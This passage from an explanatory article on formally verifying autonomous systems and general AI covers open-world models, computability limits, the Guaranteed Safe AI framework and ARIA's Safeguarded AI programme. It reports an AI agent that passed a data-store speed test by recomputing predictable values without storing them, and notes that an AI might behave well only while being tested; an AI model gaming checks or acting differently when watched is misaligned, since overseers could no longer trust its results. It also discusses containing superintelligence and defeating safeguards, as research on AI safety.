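The argument means that somebody has to support the model with evidence from the real world, and this evidence can be strong or weak. It does not show that any particular model is wrong, and it applies equally to bridges and to every test in a simulator. A spirit level is enough to check a model of a slope, but no comparable instrument exists for the behaviour of everyone on a city's roads. This is one reason why Dietterich held that safety in an open world cannot be proved.

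*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) says that nobody can model an aspect of the environment that nobody knows about. It calls for methods that detect when a system's model no longer fits its surroundings. It says that neither run-time monitors nor existing methods for recognizing unfamiliar data were designed to do this.

### A model wide enough to include everything

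Engineers could try to cover every case by letting any object in the model appear anywhere and move in any direction. They then wouldn't need to think of each case individually.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) explains why trying to prove an autonomous system safe for every possible sensor input is unlikely to work. It identifies five challenges to proving an AI system correct: modelling its environment, specifying what it should do, modelling a system that learns, building tools that can handle a system of its size, and designing it to be correct from the start.

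On the first challenge, they note that over-approximation has worked well for device drivers because a driver exchanges a known set of signals with the rest of the computer. For a car in rush-hour traffic, even listing the variables that matter may be impossible. They expect an over-approximate model of the traffic to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

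The robot with the two doors shows how a spurious report arises. When its corrected reading is 1.5, its height is either 0.5 or 2.5. If the engineers simplify this to "between 0.5 and 2.5", the statement is still true, but it also allows a height of 1.5, where the robot would hit the wall between the doors. The proof then fails, although the robot is as safe as before.

With a wider model, some of the reported failures are real. The argument then becomes a dilemma:

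- A proof carries over to the world only if the model includes everything that can happen there.
- In an open environment, nobody knows everything that can happen, so only a model that allows almost anything is certain to qualify.
- Such a model allows events in which no controller is safe.

Engineers cannot prove the system safe if their model of the environment allows every possible sensor input. They may succeed with a model that excludes some inputs, but then they cannot be certain that the proof covers everything that will happen.

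A car on an open road can meet situations in which braking cannot prevent a collision. For example, a lorry may be standing 100 m ahead while a van follows close behind. The car must brake at 4.5 m/s² to avoid the lorry, but the van will hit it if it brakes harder than 3 m/s², and better sensors would not help. A load may also fall from a bridge 20 m in front of a car that needs 25 m to stop. Such events are rare but do happen, so engineers who exclude them from the model need to estimate how rare they are.

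The dilemma's seriousness depends on which events the model has to allow. Metro operators avoid it by building barriers that prevent most of the troublesome events. Some researchers instead keep a wide model and prove a weaker property, as Mitsch and colleagues did with "passive safety" for ground robots.

Seshia and colleagues propose that the system should help identify its assumptions. During design, engineers would derive conditions on the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check efficiently while it operates. Ideally, these would be the weakest sufficient conditions, which fail least often. But the system must also be able to monitor them and explain them to a person, so engineers may have to settle for stronger ones. The researchers report success only in simple cases.

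When a monitor can detect a failed assumption, engineers still have to design the system's response separately and verify it too. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects a car's brakes getting weaker. The car could brake earlier from then on, stop altogether, or drive only in less hazardous conditions, and detecting the problem does not determine which of these it should do.

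### Limits on computation

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. People who argue that computer science has already shown AI systems to be unverifiable usually rely on this theorem.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine whether a program will harm people. Their proof takes any program T and any input for it, and constructs a new program that first runs T on that input in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes, so an algorithm that could always predict harm could also determine whether any given program finishes on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. *The Unverifiability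 of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which uses the same construction with other behaviour in place of the harmful act.

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. Their conclusion also assumes that such an AI must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as its input. They acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling. But they think these restrictions would prevent an AI from helping with problems such as epidemics and climate change.

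The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge disputed this in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that Rice's theorem concerns procedures that must work for any program, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers could also design an advanced AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

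CSER is right that the theorem rules out a checker that gives the correct answer for every program. Practical tools do not attempt this. Astrée raises false alarms on some correct programs, and a run-time monitor checks the main controller's commands instead of predicting them.

The reply is less reassuring when AI agents write and run new programs, as they now commonly do. Their designers would have to restrict what the programs can do or require a proof with each one. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) recommends the second approach. It proves that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour above a certain level of complexity, but a verifier can still accept a behaviour that comes with its own proof.

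*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) also recommends designing AI for verification, by building it from parts and operations that engineers have already proved correct. The paper shows that the theorem does not apply to an ordinary neural network of fixed size, because each run takes a fixed number of steps. In principle, one could check every input, but a network with L bits of input has 2^L possible inputs, which is far too many even for TaxiNet's small images. The guarantee that checking is possible in principle can also disappear if a program runs the network in a loop until some stopping condition is met. A fixed limit on the number of steps restores it.

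Machines that move have a similar theoretical limit. A hybrid system, such as the braking robot, combines the separate steps of a program with continuous motion. Abou El Wafa and Platzer (2026), in *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability*, note that no algorithm can decide which states such a system can reach, except in the most restricted cases. Part of the difficulty comes from demanding unrealistic precision, such as checking that a distance is exactly zero. No real controller can do this, because it would have to check infinitely many decimal places.

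If a system can reach a state robustly, meaning that tiny changes make no difference, a proof of this always exists and a computer can find it. Engineers can therefore find a robust failure by searching long enough. If the system is safe, however, the same search may never end. To prove safety, somebody usually has to find an invariant, as for the braking robot.

Time is the obstacle to verifying networks of ReLUs like those in ACAS Xu, because the problem is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem remains hard even for networks with a single layer and very simple specifications. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and researchers have still proved properties of the ACAS Xu networks.

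These results, including Rice's theorem, apply whether or not the environment is open. An open environment makes the computation harder mainly because it requires larger models and more complex perception software.

### Requirements that nobody can define for a sensor

A proof needs a precisely stated property, but some requirements, such as "do not hit a pedestrian", depend on concepts that have no precise definition in terms of sensor readings. To prove that software recognizes every pedestrian from its camera images, someone would first have to state which images show a pedestrian.

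A pedestrian is hard to define precisely. Defining one as an object between 0.5 and 2 m tall that moves at less than 3 m/s would include dogs and rolling bins and exclude a person lying in the road. A definition in terms of pixels would also have to handle people behind umbrellas and pictures of people on the sides of buses. Developers instead rely on labelled example images, which do not specify the right answer for all other images.

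Seshia and colleagues consider it hard, and perhaps impossible, to write a formal specification for a component that has to match human judgment in this way. They suggest specifying the whole system instead. That specification could require a moving car to keep a minimum distance from any object, without defining "pedestrian".

Requiring a vehicle to keep its distance from every object works well where only distance matters, as with trains on a track or two aircraft in the sky. But a car that follows this rule will brake for a drifting plastic bag, and a van close behind might hit the car. If the car may ignore bags, its software has to distinguish a bag from a child, which again requires defining them. Some duties towards pedestrians also involve more than distance, such as stopping for someone waiting to cross.

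Leahy and colleagues discuss the requirement "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". It involves how the car perceives a pedestrian in its sensor signals, decides what to do, and carries out the decision. Engineers describe each of these steps in different terms. They may be able to verify each step separately, but combining the results into one claim about the car is much harder.

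People also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to mention. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to speed up a data store, a program that saves values and returns them on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The test values were predictable, so the program calculated them again when asked. Nobody had written down that a data store must store data, and the researchers admit they would not have thought of it either.

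Even a more carefully written specification probably can't rule out all unacceptable behaviour, because people often recognize such behaviour only when they see it. A driving instructor can tell that a learner passed a cyclist too aggressively without being able to state a general rule that covers every such case.

Engineers can still make part of the claim about pedestrians precise. They can prove that the car stops in time if its perception software reports every person within a certain distance. To find out how often the software misses someone within that distance, they have to compare its reports with the judgments of people who look at the same scenes.

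## Guaranteed safe AI: the proposal to extend such proofs to general AI

A self-driving car can do little more than steer, accelerate and brake, but a general AI system can write software, give medical advice or design molecules. A proof that such a system is safe would have to cover what its output leads people and machines to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for such proofs. The 17 researchers who wrote it include Wing and Seshia, who had already written about the difficulty of verifying systems that learn.

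They doubt that tests alone can show a powerful AI to be safe. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognize a test and behave well only while it lasts. The framework therefore relies on three components:

- A world model is an environment model that describes how the AI's output affects the world.
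- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier establishes how reliably the AI meets the specification within the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it. But the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, which is hard in an open environment.

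### Levels for each component

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table shows the lowest level, the highest and one in between.

| Component | Lowest | Intermediate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: experts audit probabilistic models of cause and effect | 5: the specification must hold in every possible world |
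| Specification | 0: none | 3: people write limited properties in a formal language | 7: the specification covers everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Only a level 5 world model would cover every state of the world. This level suits a claim about a program alone, such as that it handles every value a sensor can deliver, but not a claim that the braking robot never hits the obstacle, because the model would include worlds where the brakes fail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels, with level 5 for sensors and weaker models for people. These weaker models can list a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one.

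The specification is hardest to write for the most general systems. A specification that forbids a chatbot from giving harmful advice, for example, needs a detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simpler substitute, such as a list of forbidden topics, may work until a capable AI finds harmful outputs that the list allows.

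Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or higher. At level 8, it can calculate how much of the system's behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, it proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero. A proof checker can confirm a formal proof, so the proof does not have to reach level 10.

### From a rulebook to a certificate

One of the framework's examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook", a ranked set of rules that each score the car's behaviour. A rule against hitting people might rank above a rule against entering closed lanes, which would settle in advance the kind of conflict that Waymo's cars faced. The world model is a set of scenarios, drawn partly from experts and partly from data, that describe the road, the weather, other road users and the car's own parts.

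In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, a gap of at least 40.4 m rules out a collision if the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and the other assumptions hold. Suppose that, in the world model, at most one hard stop in 100,000 exceeds 8 m/s². A certificate for this scenario might then give an upper limit of one collision per 100,000 hard stops, with a proof that a computer can check.

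The computer cannot check the figure of one in 100,000. By the rule of three, engineers would need recordings of about 300,000 hard stops, none harder than 8 m/s², to support it. The design also includes run-time monitors and a backup controller, which has a smaller specification and relies on weaker assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, and the AI provably meets the specification within the model, then the AI meets it in reality for n steps with a probability of at least:

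(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step lasts one second and ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees an hour of safe driving with a probability of 99.6%, but 1,000 hours with a probability of only 2.7%. The car may do much better, because a wrong model does not always cause an accident. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 hours, ε would have to be about one in 360 million. Engineers would need roughly 300,000 hours of driving without an error in the model to support that figure.

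A large fleet could collect that many hours, but they are good evidence only if conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations nobody has seen before, so past data would be weaker evidence for general AI than for cars.

### Provably safe systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to the 2024 framework, proposed a more demanding programme in 2023 that would require a proof of safety before a machine could operate. Chips would run only programs that came with a proof, drones would take off only with one, and DNA synthesizers would fill only orders that included one. Terrorists who used an AI to design a virus would then need a proof of safety at every stage, from design to release.

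The programme starts with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their chips. Engineers would first build simple sensors, memory and processors, and prove from the laws of physics that each one meets its specification or reveals that it has failed. They would then combine these parts into larger systems, and combine the proofs to cover those systems.

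The 2024 framework allows weaker guarantees, such as a limit on the probability of harm or even an estimate that becomes accurate only as the computer does more work. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using proof alongside testing and other methods. Tegmark and Omohundro consider proof the only way to be sure of controlling an AI more intelligent than people, because no intelligence can do what is provably impossible. But a proof shows that something is impossible only if the proof's assumptions hold.

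Some of the proposed products need much less modelling. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, hardware that erases its secret keys if someone tampers with it, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on it since mid-2024 through a £59 million programme. Dalrymple designed the programme, which runs until the end of 2027.

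The original plan followed the framework closely. Theorists would develop languages for world models and specifications, and a non-profit organization would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would then apply the resulting "gatekeeper" AI in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

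ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million went to tools for writing and checking proofs. ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though projects from the first round continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, one reason was that the programme had wrongly assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available.

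Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to produce proofs for widely used software and hardware. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), teams work in eight-week sprints, and an independent red team attacks the results of each sprint.

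*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the projects, Keystone, which involves researchers at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. They are building verified software for running language models. The software should prevent an attacker from stopping the service or accessing the queries of another customer on the same chip. Like the proof that seL4 keeps programs apart, such a proof would protect the computer that runs the AI, but it would not restrict what the AI tells its users.

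Most of the other work in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is on foundations. The programme lists 22 theory projects, which are meant to produce a common language for models that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks. One line of research is on certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller reduces the frequency error x in a power grid by at least 10% every second, without overshooting. Then x² falls by at least 19% every second, so the error can never grow. For a complex grid, an AI could search for a quantity that always falls in this way, and a small program would check that it does.

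One of the first applications is in pharmaceutical supply chains. A team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them, built mathematical models of the processes and identified where verified AI could help. It is now working with companies to build and test products. Ammann intends to move on to medical devices, energy systems and other physical applications as the tools improve. As evidence that the approach can work on a real machine, she cites the HACMS helicopter, but the proofs covered its software, not its flight. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now heads ARIA.

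### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a proof tool to check the landing computer of the Perseverance Mars rover for every legal input, but they did not prove that the rover would land. Dickson would expect such proofs to exist already for drones or DNA synthesizers if they were practical, because they would be worth a lot of money.

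Biology is the clearest case. One of the framework's examples is an AI that approves a DNA sequence only if its risk of harmful use is below a set limit. Calculating that risk requires predicting what the molecule would do in a human body. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would have to start from the exact state of a particular body, which nobody can measure.

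Omohundro replies that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have reliable models built on them. He also argues that engineers can design new systems for verification, so they don't need to verify existing ones. This answers Dickson's objection for a lock or a memory chip, but not for a human body, which nobody designed. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that must be observed.

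Omohundro mainly wants to protect computers and other infrastructure against attack. He expected AI to make proofs fast and cheap, and for software this has largely happened, as Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries show. But a program that resists every attack can still harm other systems. It might send ordinary requests to somebody else's database and trigger an unknown fault. To rule this out, the proof would need a model of that database and of every other system the program can reach.

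Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis and gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for existing proof tools. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof but make the conclusion irrelevant. This is a serious objection to verifying the model itself, but it does not apply to a verifier that checks only the model's outputs.

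Such a verifier still needs a world model, and Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, since somebody then has to show that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them.

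Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must have an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI carrying out a plan only has to predict that the plan will reach its goal, while a verifier also has to predict the harmful side effects. People may also be unable to understand or audit the AI's model.

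Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, which is now the focus of ARIA's programme, but does not see it as a substitute for making AI safe. Learned systems will remain better at some tasks than any program that people can write and verify. *The Singapore Consensus* similarly notes that a physicist can program a method for steering a rocket, but not the method by which she recognizes her mother. Building only AI tools that answer questions and never act would not help either, because a user can automate a loop that asks such a tool for the next action and carries it out.

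### What counts as a guarantee

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers can find out how much it costs to produce proofs with AI and whether verified programs perform as well as learned ones. They can also test a model of cells or of human behaviour by comparing its predictions with new observations, although this would not show that the model includes everything that matters.

Other disagreements are about what to call the result, and can arise even when both sides agree on every number. In the car example, the certificate allowed at most one collision per 100,000 hard stops. Dalrymple and colleagues would call this a guarantee because it follows from a stated model, while Dickson would call it an estimate because nobody has proved that the model matches the road.

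The difference matters most when someone is trying to cause harm. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves 1% of harmful requests. If the errors are independent, an attacker who makes 100 different harmful requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. The chance is higher if the attacker can work out which requests the verifier wrongly approves. A regulator who requires a "guarantee" would therefore have to specify the largest acceptable probability of failure, whether it applies to typical users or to determined attackers, and what evidence must support the world model.
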